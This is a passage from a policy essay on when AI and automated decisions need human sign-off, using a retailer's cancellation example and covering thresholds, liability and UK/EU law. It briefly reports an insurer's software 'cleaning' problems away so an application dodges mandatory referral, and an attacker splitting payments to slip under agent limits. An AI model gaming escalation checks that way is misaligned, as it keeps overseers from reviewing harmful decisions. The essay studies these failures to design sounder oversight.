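The left side is the probability that all four conditions hold. On the right, s(a) is the severity of the action and α is the confidence required, which never falls as severity rises. The retailer might require 90 per cent confidence to move a delivery by a day and 99 per cent to cancel an order. With 95 per cent confidence in each action, the system would then move the delivery without sign-off but need sign-off to cancel the order.

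*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) defines three levels of authority: actions the system takes alone, actions it may only propose, and actions it may never take, whatever anyone instructs. The paper's hospital agent reads charts alone, drafts discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, and may never sign a discharge order. This limit is stricter than Armesto and Kolb's envelope, which lets a person approve actions that lie outside it. A person must carry out a prohibited action personally, so a hurried approval cannot let the system take it.

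A more capable system does not automatically justify a wider limit. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a company can require even a very capable agent to seek approval. The right amount of autonomy may also depend on a company's place in the supply chain. Trumpler and colleagues ran AI agents through the beer distribution game, a simulation in which each company orders stock from the next one in the chain. The overall link between autonomy and cost was weak, but more autonomy helped companies nearer the producer and harmed those nearer the customer, such as retailers. Although the result comes from one simulated game, it gives the retailer a reason not to copy its supplier's limits.

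### What the usual triggers miss

An organisation still has to decide which actions need sign-off. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical rule, under which the system refers an action to a person if its confidence is too low, the action is irreversible, or the action costs more than a set budget. Other common triggers are the number of people affected, the novelty of the action, its legal effect, and its effects outside the department responsible for the decision.

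A money limit is easy to check, but it leaves out what a retailer's cancellation costs the supplier. In Britain, HM Treasury's *DAO 02/26 letter* (2026), which sets out when departments need the Treasury's consent, counts commitments that could raise costs or reduce revenue elsewhere in government, even if the department itself spends nothing. A retailer could likewise count a supplier's loss as its own payment, but its rule would have to include losses outside the company, whereas the Treasury's covers only effects within government.

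Requiring sign-off for irreversible effects is harder than it sounds. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration: someone must have saved the earlier state in full, the system must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. The third requirement fails as soon as a supplier reads a retailer's cancellation. Restoring can also do damage. In the paper's tests, putting back a saved copy of a file erased work that someone else had added since.

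The reversibility trigger also misses harm that happens before a remedy arrives. A warehouse worker may get full back pay for a lost shift three weeks after the rent was due. The trigger also requires sign-off for trivial actions, such as the emails the retailer sends customers all day, because an email can't be unsent. Classifying actions by reversibility did not reduce interruptions in Waghmare and Sufi's study. Across 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks, their method would have asked for approval 1,904 times, against 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or changes data. People may also disagree about how to classify actions. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, 75 ratings matched the draft labels and 67 were more cautious.

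**Number of people affected.** Counting people gives a small loss the same weight as a ruinous one. The customers' 60,000 euros of harm might be 1,200 people losing 50 euros each, while the supplier is one affected party losing 250,000 euros. If sign-off were required for decisions affecting at least 100 people, the delivery changes would need it and the cancellation would not. A headcount is more useful as a warning that small losses per person could add up to a large total.

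**Novelty.** HM Treasury requires consent for any spending that is novel, contentious or "repercussive" (likely to have consequences elsewhere in the public sector), even when the amount is far below a department's limit. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Public Finance Manual* has the same requirement, and its definition of novel includes anything that might set a precedent or that the public body has not done before. These rules direct scrutiny to decisions where past experience is least useful, but they miss harm that has become routine. The retailer's system may cancel orders every week, and the cancellation that ruins a supplier looks much like the 500 before it. Also, a system can flag a case as new only if its data show the difference, and the data may not show that this supplier makes furniture to order.

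**Legal effect.** Armesto and Kolb list legal commitments among the actions that need much stricter conditions, and Article 22 of the GDPR uses legal effect as one of its tests. Applied strictly at the retailer, this trigger would stop thousands of routine orders, because every purchase creates a contract. It would also miss the shift cuts, which stay within contracted hours but may still leave a worker short of money.

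**Effects beyond the owning department.** This trigger comes closest to the retailer's problem, because the purchasing department's forecast also cut warehouse shifts and moved deliveries. Such effects are easy to miss, since the purchasing software does not need to check the rota. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes the same weakness in chains of AI agents, where each agent carries out any request that breaks no firm rule and a harm that depends on context passes down the chain. A department may also prefer not to notice wider effects, because admitting them means asking permission. HM Treasury deals with this by making its own view binding when it disagrees with a department about whether spending is repercussive. The retailer would need to give somebody outside purchasing the same power.

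Separate triggers also miss jobs with several moderate risks. In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), from the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, score jobs on four risks from 0 to 1 before deciding whether to automate them. A score of 0.70 on any risk prevents full automation, as does a weighted average of 0.60. A job that scores 0.65 on all four therefore passes each separate test but fails on the average. The weights reflect the judgment of the lab's experts, so another bank could reasonably choose others. Estimating harm in money also involves judgment, but it puts the harm and the cost of a review on the same scale.

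### A rule that compares harm with the cost of asking

The simplest such rule compares the harm from a mistake with the burden of asking a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that if a mistake is four times as bad as having to ask, a system should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 75 per cent. At 75 per cent, one decision in four is wrong, so the expected harm from acting equals the burden of asking. Their formula assumes that asking always prevents the mistake. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which concerns AI agents that refer tasks to a more senior agent, drops this assumption. Asking is then more worthwhile when the senior agent is reliable, when errors are harmful and when asking is easy.

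The same reasoning gives a rule for sign-off. Let p be the chance that a decision is wrong after passing every check, and H the harm from a wrong decision that nobody can undo. Without sign-off, the expected harm is p × H. A reviewer who catches a share c of wrong decisions prevents p × H × c of that harm.

Against this, the organisation pays R for the reviewer's time and D for the delay. It also loses B on average because the reviewer sometimes blocks a good decision. Sign-off is therefore worth requiring when

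p × H × c > R + D + B

H leaves out harm that the organisation will put right afterwards, which is only reasonable if it really does so.

For the retailer's plan, suppose that 2 per cent of the decisions that pass the checks are wrong and that a reviewer catches half of them. H is the 400,000 euros from the original example. The reviewer's time costs 150 euros and the delay 1,000. B is 490 euros, the retailer's average loss if the reviewer blocked one good decision in 100 and each blocked decision cost 50,000 euros.

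Without sign-off, the expected harm is 2 per cent of 400,000 euros, or 8,000 euros. The reviewer prevents half of that, 4,000 euros, at a cost of 1,640 euros. Sign-off therefore leaves everyone a combined 2,360 euros better off on average. The cost is the same in every row of the table.

| Assumptions | Harm prevented on average | Is sign-off worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| p = 2%, H = €400,000, c = 0.5 | €4,000 | Yes |
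| Reviewer catches one wrong decision in ten (c = 0.1) | €800 | No |
| Reviewer catches about one in five (c = 0.205) | €1,640 | Break-even |
| Only 0.5% of checked decisions are wrong | €1,000 | No |
| Retailer counts only its own harm (H = €60,000) | €600 | No |
| Retailer counts only its own harm and the reviewer catches everything (c = 1) | €1,200 | No |

The result depends heavily on how many wrong decisions the reviewer catches. A manager who catches half of them is well worth the money, while one who catches a tenth is a net loss. Each extra request lengthens the queue, which raises D, and tires the reviewer, which lowers c. An organisation that adds sign-off to many small decisions can therefore make it worthless for the large ones. The formula treats each decision separately and leaves out this effect, so an organisation with a busy reviewer should set the risk threshold higher than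 the formula suggests.

With the other figures unchanged, the set level of risk comes out at 164,000 euros of irreversible harm. Below that, the system acts alone.

The last two rows of the table are the most troubling. If the retailer counts only its own 60,000 euros, sign-off prevents 600 euros of harm at a cost of 1,640, so the retailer skips it. That is sensible by its own accounts, but the review is worth far more than it costs when everyone's losses are counted. Better software or training for the reviewer would not solve this, because the retailer would skip sign-off even with a perfect reviewer. The retailer has to count other people's losses, either by choice or because a contract or law requires it.

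Adding everyone's losses together also raises a fairness problem. Staff bear the smallest share of the harm in the example, 30,000 euros, but a lost shift may hurt a warehouse worker more than the same sum hurts a company. An organisation can give such losses extra weight in H, but somebody has to choose the weight. Those who want a human decision whenever people are seriously affected will also object that a worker's claim to have someone consider the case should not depend on whether the review is worthwhile. The rule does not resolve this objection, because it shows only where a review does more good than harm overall.

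### Splitting a decision to stay under the limit

A fixed threshold encourages people to split decisions into smaller ones. The supplier's share of the harm is 250,000 euros, which is above the level for sign-off. If the retailer cancelled the order in five parts, each part would do 50,000 euros of harm, reviewing each part would prevent 500 euros of harm on average, and none would need sign-off.

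This can happen unintentionally. The retailer's plan was already split because three departments owned it. Taken separately, the supplier's losses justify a review, since it would prevent 2,500 euros of harm, but the customers' losses (600 euros) and the staff's (300 euros) do not. The cancellation would wait for a manager while the shift cuts went ahead, even though both relied on the same forecast.

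The usual reply is to compare the total cost with the limit. HM Treasury requires departments to do this using a project's whole-life cost, not this year's payment. If a contract leaves the final amount open, the department must use the highest possible figure. If costs later rise above the limit, the department needs consent for the entire cost, including money already spent. Payment systems for AI agents have similar protection. According to *ActWithin* (2026), the AP2 protocol, which lets people authorise an agent to pay on their behalf, already allows limits on total spending and on the number of payments.

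Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a company with many purchasing agents in which an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into payments that were each below the single-payment limit. Checks on each payment let the full amount through. A shared running total of the company's exposure let through $459,000, however small the payments were.

These replies work best when the pieces obviously belong together, such as payments under one contract. Only the forecast links the retailer's three actions, so its software would have to record which forecast caused each action and apply the threshold to all the actions from the same forecast together.

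### Small decisions that add up

Small decisions can also add up to a large risk when nobody has split up a larger one. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's main simulation had 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The company was willing to risk losing $250,000 in a day. An alert about rising prices gave every agent a good reason to buy at the same time. Each order passed its own check, but the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. With ten agents it stayed within the limit, and with 1,000 it reached 48 times the limit.

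The alternative was an account shared by all the agents. Before each purchase, the software reserves an estimate of the loss that would remain after any recovery, and it refuses or refers the purchase if the total would exceed the limit. This kept the company within its limit in every run. A simpler method, which stopped all buying once losses reached the limit, did much worse when losses were reported late, because the purchases had already gone through.

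The shared account has drawbacks. It let through only 14 per cent of the purchases that the price alert set off, and some of the rest may have been good ones. It also depends on realistic estimates, and Mohammadi and Bindschaedler name pricing losses that tend to happen together as the main unsolved problem.

Sign-off can be worthwhile for small decisions that share a cause, even when reviewing each decision is not. Suppose the retailer's system makes 40 cancellations, each of which would do 10,000 euros of irreversible harm if it were wrong. Reviewing them one by one would prevent 100 euros of harm each, or 4,000 in total, and would cost 65,600 euros. If the cancellations have unrelated causes, it is better not to review them. But if they all rest on one forecast, a person can review and sign off the forecast once for 1,640 euros and prevent the same 4,000 euros of harm.

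Repeated harm to the same person needs a separate total. A worker who might hardly notice losing one shift a month may fall behind on rent after losing one every week. The harm grows faster than the number of lost shifts, so a limit on each decision is not enough to detect it. The retailer could keep a running total of harm to each worker and supplier, and require sign-off when any total becomes too large.

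Rodríguez Arias and colleagues apply a related idea to whole processes. They call the build-up "automation debt" and issue a warning when software handles at least 80 per cent of the working time in a process, unless regulation requires a human at any step. That exception seems too generous, since a required reviewer who approves everything provides no protection.

### When the system estimates its own risk

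The rule needs a value for p, and the easiest source is the system itself. Relying on the system's own estimate is a serious weakness, because a system that is wrong about a decision may also be wrong about how sure it should be. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on tasks drawn from real human decisions, including hotel cancellations, loan applications and the moderation of online comments. They inferred each model's confidence from how often it asked a person. The model was overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66 per cent).

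Averages can hide large errors in a model's estimates of its own accuracy. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80 per cent, close to its actual accuracy of 78. But its estimates were up to 38 percentage points too low on some loan applications and up to 27 too high on some online comments. A company that looked only at the average would have trusted the model. All eight models tested are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may estimate their accuracy better, but a company would have to test that on its own decisions.

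The same study found a partial solution. When the researchers trained one model to work out the expected cost before deciding, and told it how accurate its predictions were in cases of that type, it made the right choice almost every time. Without that figure, its accuracy fell to about 84 per cent, because it made one up. So a system can apply the rule if it is given p.

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, argues that a system's authority should depend mainly on validation from outside the system, not on the confidence it reports. This points to the organisation's own records. Dixon also suggests a middle course between acting and asking, in which the system's recommendation is blended with that of an independently tested method. For example, if the AI forecast implies cancelling a whole order and last year's sales imply keeping it, a retailer might cancel a third.

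The retailer doesn't need a precise value for p either. With the other figures unchanged, sign-off breaks even when about 0.8 per cent of checked decisions are wrong. A review of 500 past cancellations would often show whether the system's error rate is above or below that level, since an error rate of 0.8 per cent would produce about four mistakes and a rate of 2 per cent about ten.

A system can also lower the apparent risk without estimating any probability. Kurady and colleagues give the example of an insurer that must refer an application to a person if it has three or more significant problems. The software finds four. It then removes one by correcting an address, another by treating a past loss as a duplicate, and a third by classing a wrong floor area as minor. One problem remains, so nobody refers the application. Any one of these steps alone would have left three problems and triggered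 a referral. Counting the problems in the original documents instead of the software's cleaned-up version would prevent this.

Armesto and Kolb's conditions, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's shared account and the rule for sign-off all depend on someone outside the system to set the important values. The retailer can set p from its own records. H is harder to set because most of the harm falls on the supplier, and only the supplier knows how much material it has bought and whether anyone else would take the furniture.

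## The case for letting checked systems act and correcting mistakes afterwards

A third group would have let the retailer's plan take effect on Monday without asking anyone, because it had passed every check. They would put the money and attention that sign-off takes into finding the plans that go wrong, reversing what the retailer still can, and compensating people for what it can't. This also avoids the hardest estimate in the rule for sign-off. Nobody has to guess beforehand what a cancellation would cost the supplier, because the supplier can show afterwards what it lost.

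Supporters of this approach argue that software treats people more consistently than managers do, that waiting for sign-off harms the people sign-off is meant to protect, and that companies can undo most automated actions. They add that a company that has to pay for its mistakes will take care without a rule specifying how.

### Consistent treatment and the cost of waiting

Two purchasing managers can reach different decisions on identical orders, and one may be more lenient with a supplier she has known for years. A fixed rule gives suppliers with identical orders the same answer, so they can predict it and plan for it. If the retailer finds a fault in the rule, it can correct it once for everybody. This argument applies better to a fixed forecasting formula than to an agent built on a language model, which can respond differently to the same request.

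Consistency also spreads mistakes. A manager who misjudges demand for garden furniture harms the suppliers on her own list, but an error in a forecast harms every garden furniture supplier until someone notices it. Consistency is therefore an advantage only if the organisation looks for mistakes and finds them quickly.

Waiting for a review can cost suppliers more than it saves them. Suppose the retailer's system selects 100 orders to cancel, each with a different supplier, and two of the cancellations are mistakes that would cost the supplier 250,000 euros each. A reviewer catches one of the two, as in the earlier example, saving 250,000 euros. Each supplier keeps spending 1,000 euros a day on materials until it learns the outcome. If the review takes five days, the 99 suppliers who lose their orders anyway waste 495,000 euros, about twice what the review saved. If it takes one day, they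 waste 99,000 euros, less than the review saved. The savings and the waste are equal when the review takes about two and a half days.

Staff and customers also benefit from hearing about changes early. A warehouse worker who learns on Monday that Friday's shift is cancelled has four days to look for other work, but only one if a manager considers the plan until Thursday.

These sums are a reason to avoid slow sign-off more than sign-off itself. A retailer avoids most of the cost if its director can answer the same afternoon, although that becomes harder as requests pile up.

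### What a small share of irreversible actions can show

There is some evidence that companies can undo most automated actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents running on the company's Claude models. A tool call is a request from an agent to other software, for example to run code or send a message. Claude classified each call from its context. About 80 per cent of the calls seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent seemed to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8 per cent, roughly 8,000 calls, seemed irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer.

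The 73 per cent is an upper limit. When the researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none. For example, a transcript may contain a customer's message that the agent is only moderating. It could miss human involvement too, because a customer's staff may review results in systems that Anthropic cannot see. The researchers also could not always tell real actions from tests, and they suspect that several of the riskiest groups of calls were security evaluations.

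The sample also covers only one provider, from late 2025 to early 2026. Software engineering made up nearly half of it, and programmers can test code before releasing it. Customer service, sales and e-commerce, which are closer to the retailer's work, each made up a few per cent at most. Anthropic expected agents to move into riskier work, so the shares may already have changed.

Even if the figures were exact, the share of calls would be a poor measure of the share of harm. Suppose the retailer's system makes 1,000 tool calls on Monday. The first 997 read stock levels, compare past sales and look up contract terms, and the last three cancel the order, change the rota and move the deliveries. Those three calls, 0.3 per cent of the total, cause all 400,000 euros of harm. Some of them might not even count as irreversible, because software can change a rota back in a second. Anthropic's researchers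 looked at each call in isolation and acknowledge that they could not reconstruct how separate actions combine.

If 0.8 per cent of calls are irreversible, an organisation that required sign-off only for those would interrupt its agents less than once in every 100 calls. This supports requiring sign-off above a set level of risk at least as much as it supports requiring none. People also seem to be involved in 73 per cent of the calls sampled, which weakens the case for requiring no sign-off because the sample cannot show how well agents do when nobody is involved.

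The study's data on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, fits the view better, and here Anthropic could follow whole sessions. New users let the agent run without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that people learn to supervise instead of approving, and that rules requiring a human to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells these agents and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the pattern is plausible. It doesn't carry over easily to the retailer. The programmers were watching an agent work for them and could stop it, whereas the supplier cannot interrupt the retailer's system and learns of the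 cancellation only when it arrives.

### Making companies pay for mistakes

If the supplier cannot step in, the retailer needs some other reason to care what happens to it. The usual answer is liability, meaning a legal duty to pay for the harm one causes. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared it with rules that an authority sets in advance. A law requiring sign-off is a rule of that kind. The economist Steven Shavell identified four conditions that decide which approach works better:

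- **Knowledge.** Liability works better when companies understand their own risks better than the authority does, because they can then choose the most suitable precaution.
- **Ability to pay.** Advance rules work better when a company could do more harm than it can pay for.
- **Chance of escaping a lawsuit.** Advance rules also work better when injured people are unlikely to sue.
- **Administrative cost.** Liability is usually cheaper to run, because courts deal only with cases in which someone has suffered harm, while a rule costs something every time.

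One reason to make the retailer liable is that it knows its own forecasts and past mistakes far better than any authority could. Suppose it could compare each forecast with a second, independent forecast for 500 euros, and this caught 60 per cent of the wrong plans. The comparison would prevent an average of 4,800 euros of harm per plan, against 4,000 for a reviewer who costs 1,640. A retailer that had to pay for the harm would choose the second forecast, but a law requiring sign-off would make it pay for the reviewer anyway. A retailer that might have to pay for the supplier's materials also has a reason to ask how much the supplier has bought.

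A large retail chain can pay 340,000 euros in compensation to the supplier, staff and customers. A small shop with 100,000 euros in assets cannot lose more than that, so it has less reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses injurers who own less than the harm they might do. Even a large chain could have this problem if one bad forecast led it to cancel orders with 40 suppliers, since losses of 250,000 euros each would total 10 million.

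The main weakness in the argument for liability is that the retailer may never be sued. Hardly any customer would go to court over 50 euros. Warehouse staff may never learn that they lost shifts because of a forecast about garden furniture. The supplier has good reason to sue and the records to prove its loss, but its contract allowed the cancellation, so it has no claim and liability gives the retailer no reason to avoid that loss.

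Liability also costs less to administer than sign-off. Signing off 100 plans at 1,640 euros each costs 164,000 euros, although 98 of the plans are sound. Under liability, the retailer and the injured parties argue only over the other two.

The earlier rule for sign-off shows how much liability it would take to make the retailer careful. Suppose the retailer bears the whole cost of sign-off and expects to pay a share q of the 340,000 euros that others lose when a plan is wrong. It will then choose sign-off for its own benefit when

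0.02 × 0.5 × (60,000 + 340,000 × q) > 1,640

As before, 2 per cent of plans are wrong, a reviewer catches half of those, and the retailer's own loss is 60,000 euros. The review is then worthwhile for the retailer only if q, the share of others' losses it has to pay, is above about 31 per cent. Even if every worker and customer recovered their full loss, which is more than any legal system is likely to achieve, the retailer would pay them 90,000 euros. That is 26 per cent of what others lose, so the retailer would still skip the review. It would choose to review only if it owed something to the supplier as well.

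People who favour liability can reply that the supplier could have asked for a cancellation fee. A fee would give the retailer a reason to think before cancelling. But a supplier needs bargaining power to get one, and a firm that sells most of its output to one chain has little.

Shavell's own work does not support relying on liability alone. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumed that the regulator knows too little about the risk and that injurers sometimes escape a lawsuit or cannot pay in full. Under those assumptions, either liability or regulation could be better than the other, but using both was generally best for society. In the retailer's case, that might mean a basic duty to check forecasts and to compensate people harmed by wrong ones.

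### The British rules

Britain has written much of this view into law. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation may let software alone make most decisions that significantly affect a person. It doesn't first have to justify the automation by a contract, a law or the person's consent, as Article 22 of the GDPR still requires in the EU. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. In return, the organisation must tell people about the decision afterwards and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

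The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the safeguards for automated decision-making (ADM) in draft guidance that it updated on 31 March 2026 and that was still a draft in June. According to *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a general privacy notice is not enough. A person refused a loan might need to know which data the system used, what period they covered and which risk factors it found. The organisation must also explain how to challenge the decision, and should do so when it announces the result.

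The ICO separates human involvement from human intervention. Involvement happens while the organisation is making the decision. If it is meaningful, the decision is not solely automated and the four safeguards do not apply. Intervention happens afterwards, when the affected person asks for it. A trained reviewer with authority to change the result then considers the original data and any new evidence. Spot checks by the company do not count as intervention, because the affected person has the right to start the review.

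If the retailer lets its software cut shifts that matter a great deal to a worker, the worker can demand an explanation and a review. These particular rights don't apply if a manager properly considers the cuts and signs them off. The law treats a human decision beforehand and a right to challenge afterwards as alternatives, although a conscientious manager can still be wrong and the worker may have evidence that nobody asked for.

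The duty to inform people would help warehouse staff who might otherwise never hear of the forecast. But none of the four safeguards requires the organisation to compensate people for what they lost in the meantime. Like the EU's rules, the safeguards also do not cover the furniture supplier if it is a company.

Challenges can also take too long. An organisation must act on a challenge without undue delay and within a month, though it may take two more months if the case is complex. That may be tolerable for a loan application, which the lender can reopen, but it is too slow for a dispute over next Friday's shift.

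The ICO also wants organisations to track how often reviewers change a decision, since frequent changes may mean the system is faulty. Supporters of later correction have this kind of learning in mind. But it depends on people's willingness to complain, so a system that wrongs people who seldom complain will look more accurate than it is.

### The argument over Article 22 in the EU

The European Commission proposed a smaller step in the same direction in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Article 22 now bans significant decisions by software alone, with three exceptions. The proposal would have reworded the article to permit such decisions under the same three conditions. It would also have clarified that a company could rely on the exception for decisions "necessary" for a contract even if a person could make the decision instead.

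The change to contracts matters more than the change of form. Today, if the retailer claimed that it needed automatic scheduling to carry out its employment contracts, a worker could answer that managers drew up rotas by hand for decades. That answer would no longer be enough under the Commission's wording.

The Commission's stated aim was legal certainty. Its supporters reasonably argue that a person could make almost any decision given enough time, so an exception limited to decisions no human could make would hardly ever apply. Companies would then have to rely on consent, which people often give without reading the terms.

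Critics think the Commission's proposal weakens the basic protection. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to abandon a general ban. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, written for the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues that if necessity depends on how a company has designed its service, the company can justify automation simply because its business model relies on it. The retailer, for example, could redesign its rota to change every hour, too often for any manager to keep up, and then call the software necessary.

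Both sides are right to worry about how "necessary" could be read. The exception covers almost nothing if the word means that no human could make the decision, and almost everything if it means that automation suits the company's way of working. The Commission's text ruled out the narrow reading but did not clearly rule out the broad one. Its explanatory recital told companies to use the least intrusive of several equally effective automated systems, but this compares automated systems with each other, not with a person.

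The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, changed its position several times. Its first draft, in February 2026, dropped the amendment, as EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* reports with approval. The second draft, in April, restored part of it. In the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the Presidency, then held by Cyprus, explained that it had kept the prohibition with limited exceptions because several governments had asked for this. It had also kept the Commission's point about contracts in recital 38, which guides courts on how to read the law but creates no rule.

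The Council of the EU's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), keeps the safeguards that Article 22 already requires when a company relies on a contract or consent, and the wording on Article 22 stayed the same in June. The Council's version therefore looks much closer to current law than the Commission's. The retailer would still gain the argument it needs, because a worker could not defeat the exception merely by pointing out that a manager can write a rota.

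Governments also disagreed about the whole package. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), some wanted more simplification, and many complained that nobody had assessed its impact, mainly on cookies and the definition of personal data. Supporters of reform were disappointed because the May draft deleted three of the Commission's four main changes to the GDPR, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) points out. The article also recalls its earlier warning that the authorities that read the GDPR broadly would read any new exemptions narrowly. If that is right, new wording on contracts would help companies less than either side expects.

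Ireland took over the Presidency in July, and the governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The June wording is a good guide to what they want for Article 22, though the October text may differ in detail. The agreed position has not yet changed the law.

The European Parliament had not adopted a position by late October, and talks cannot begin until it does. According to noyb, a privacy group that opposes much of the package and is cited in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, centre-left members have wanted to keep the law as it is, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. A majority for loosening Article 22 is therefore far from certain.

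## The case for telling affected people first and letting them object

Compensation would reach the furniture supplier only after it had lost its production slot. Advocates of prior notice would have sent the retailer's plan to the supplier, the warehouse staff and the customers on Monday, and waited for their answers before acting. They argue that a manager's signature can't replace this, because the manager doesn't know how much timber the supplier has bought, and because people who hear early can limit their losses even when the forecast is right.

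### Four rights of rising strength

Calls to "consult" affected people can mean four rights, which cost an organisation very different amounts:

- The right to be told. The supplier learns on Monday that the retailer will cancel the order on Wednesday. It can stop buying timber and look for another customer.
- The right to get reasons. The supplier also learns that the retailer now expects to sell 2,500 garden sets instead of 4,000, so it can see whether it knows something that the forecast leaves out.
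- The right to be heard before the decision takes effect. The supplier can answer, and someone with the power to stop the cancellation must consider the answer while the order still stands.
- The right to withhold consent. The retailer cannot cancel unless the supplier agrees.

Telling people takes little more than a message. Giving reasons means disclosing a forecast that the retailer might prefer to keep private. Hearing objections takes time, and requiring consent lets the people affected block the decision. These rights also depend on one another, because a supplier that doesn't know the reason for a cancellation can ask the retailer to reconsider but can't dispute the reason.

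A general right to withhold consent would go too far. No supplier would agree to lose an order without compensation, and this one consented to that risk when it signed a contract with a cancellation clause. If staff, supplier and customers each had a veto, hardly any plan would go ahead. Requiring consent makes sense for decisions that take away something the person was definitely promised, such as a delivery date that a customer paid extra to fix.

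A group could also give or withhold consent together. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that people affected by an AI agent commit units of a special currency for or against letting it run. The mechanism adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the result, so the number of contributors matters more than their wealth. For example, five supporters who each commit 4 units score 100 and one opponent who commits 36 scores 36, so the agent runs. This would be a poor way to decide the retailer's plan, because customers who lose very little would outvote the supplier, who bears most of the harm. The paper also limits its proposal to agents whose effects people can reverse, which rules out the cancellation.

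### What affected people know and what they can still save

The sign-off rule requires an estimate of the irreversible harm, and the supplier has most of the facts needed to make it. The retailer's manager could learn these facts only by asking, and notifying the supplier in advance makes asking routine.

The supplier wants to keep the order, so it will be tempted to exaggerate. A retailer can reduce this problem by asking for evidence it can check, such as timber invoices or the dates of other orders. Affected people also know much more about their own losses than about the decision as a whole. A forklift driver can explain how losing Friday's shift would make it harder to pay the rent, but probably can't predict demand for garden furniture any better than the software can.

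Advance notice can also prevent harm without changing the decision. If the retailer is right about weak sales, a good reviewer will approve the cancellation and the supplier will still lose the order. But with two days' warning, which sign-off alone doesn't provide, the supplier can avoid buying the last batch of timber and offer the production slot to someone else.

### Whether a fair hearing matters in itself

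Some defenders of prior notice would keep it even if objections never changed a decision. As early as 1723, an English court ordered the University of Cambridge to restore the scholar Richard Bentley's degrees because it had removed them without hearing him. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, which concerns AI in the courtroom, sorts the reasons for such rules into utilitarian, rights-based and relational theories. On a utilitarian view, a hearing is worthwhile because it leads to better decisions. A rights-based view starts from what each person is owed, and a relational view from how the procedure treats people as members of a community.

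Psychologists have some evidence that people value having a say even when it can't change the outcome. In an experiment published in 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students a goal for a work task. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenters fixed the goal, some could give it only afterwards, when it could make no difference, and some had no say. Students who spoke beforehand found the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards found it fairer than those who never spoke did.

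The result supports the claim that being heard matters in itself, but it also raises a concern, because a company could collect objections, ignore them all and still leave people feeling better treated. The argument from fairness therefore depends, as sign-off does, on somebody with power to change the decision really considering what people say.

Ji (2026) observes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on AI oversight usually centres on the professional who uses the system. Ji argues that the central question is whether the person subject to the judgment can still understand, question and reshape it.

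### A right to contest, modelled on due process

In the United States, the best-known proposal comes from the law professors Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*. They found that American proposals for regulating AI relied mostly on system-wide measures, such as audits and impact assessments, and argued for adding an individual right to contest a decision. Their model is due process, the constitutional principle that government must follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's life, liberty or property. They would extend it to decisions by private companies.

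Their main contribution is to sort such rights along two axes. The first runs from rules to standards. A rule might give a supplier two days to reply, while a standard might promise it a reasonable opportunity. Rules are easier to apply to thousands of decisions a day, but standards adapt better to unusual ones. The second runs from procedure to substance. A law can tell a company only how to handle a complaint, or it can also set the grounds on which the complainant wins. If the right is purely procedural, a supplier whose contract allowed the cancellation may get a hearing but have no grounds to object.

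Kaminski and Urban study four existing systems, two of which show why it matters who bears the loss during a dispute. Under the US Fair Credit Billing Act, a customer who disputes a credit card charge in time need not pay the disputed amount until the card company has investigated. Under American copyright law, an online platform generally takes down material when someone complains. If the uploader objects and the complainant doesn't sue, the platform restores it some two weeks later, but the uploader goes without it in the meantime. Prior notice would put the supplier in the cardholder's position, able to object before bearing the loss.

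### When American government must listen first

American courts worked out much of the law on prior hearings in disputes over benefits. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged the way officials ended their welfare payments. A caseworker who doubted someone's eligibility first discussed it with them. If a supervisor agreed that the person was ineligible, the city sent a letter giving its reasons. The recipient then had seven days to ask for a review by a more senior official and could submit a written statement. If that official also found them ineligible, the payments stopped. Recipients could then have a full hearing before an independent officer, and they recovered the missed payments if they won.

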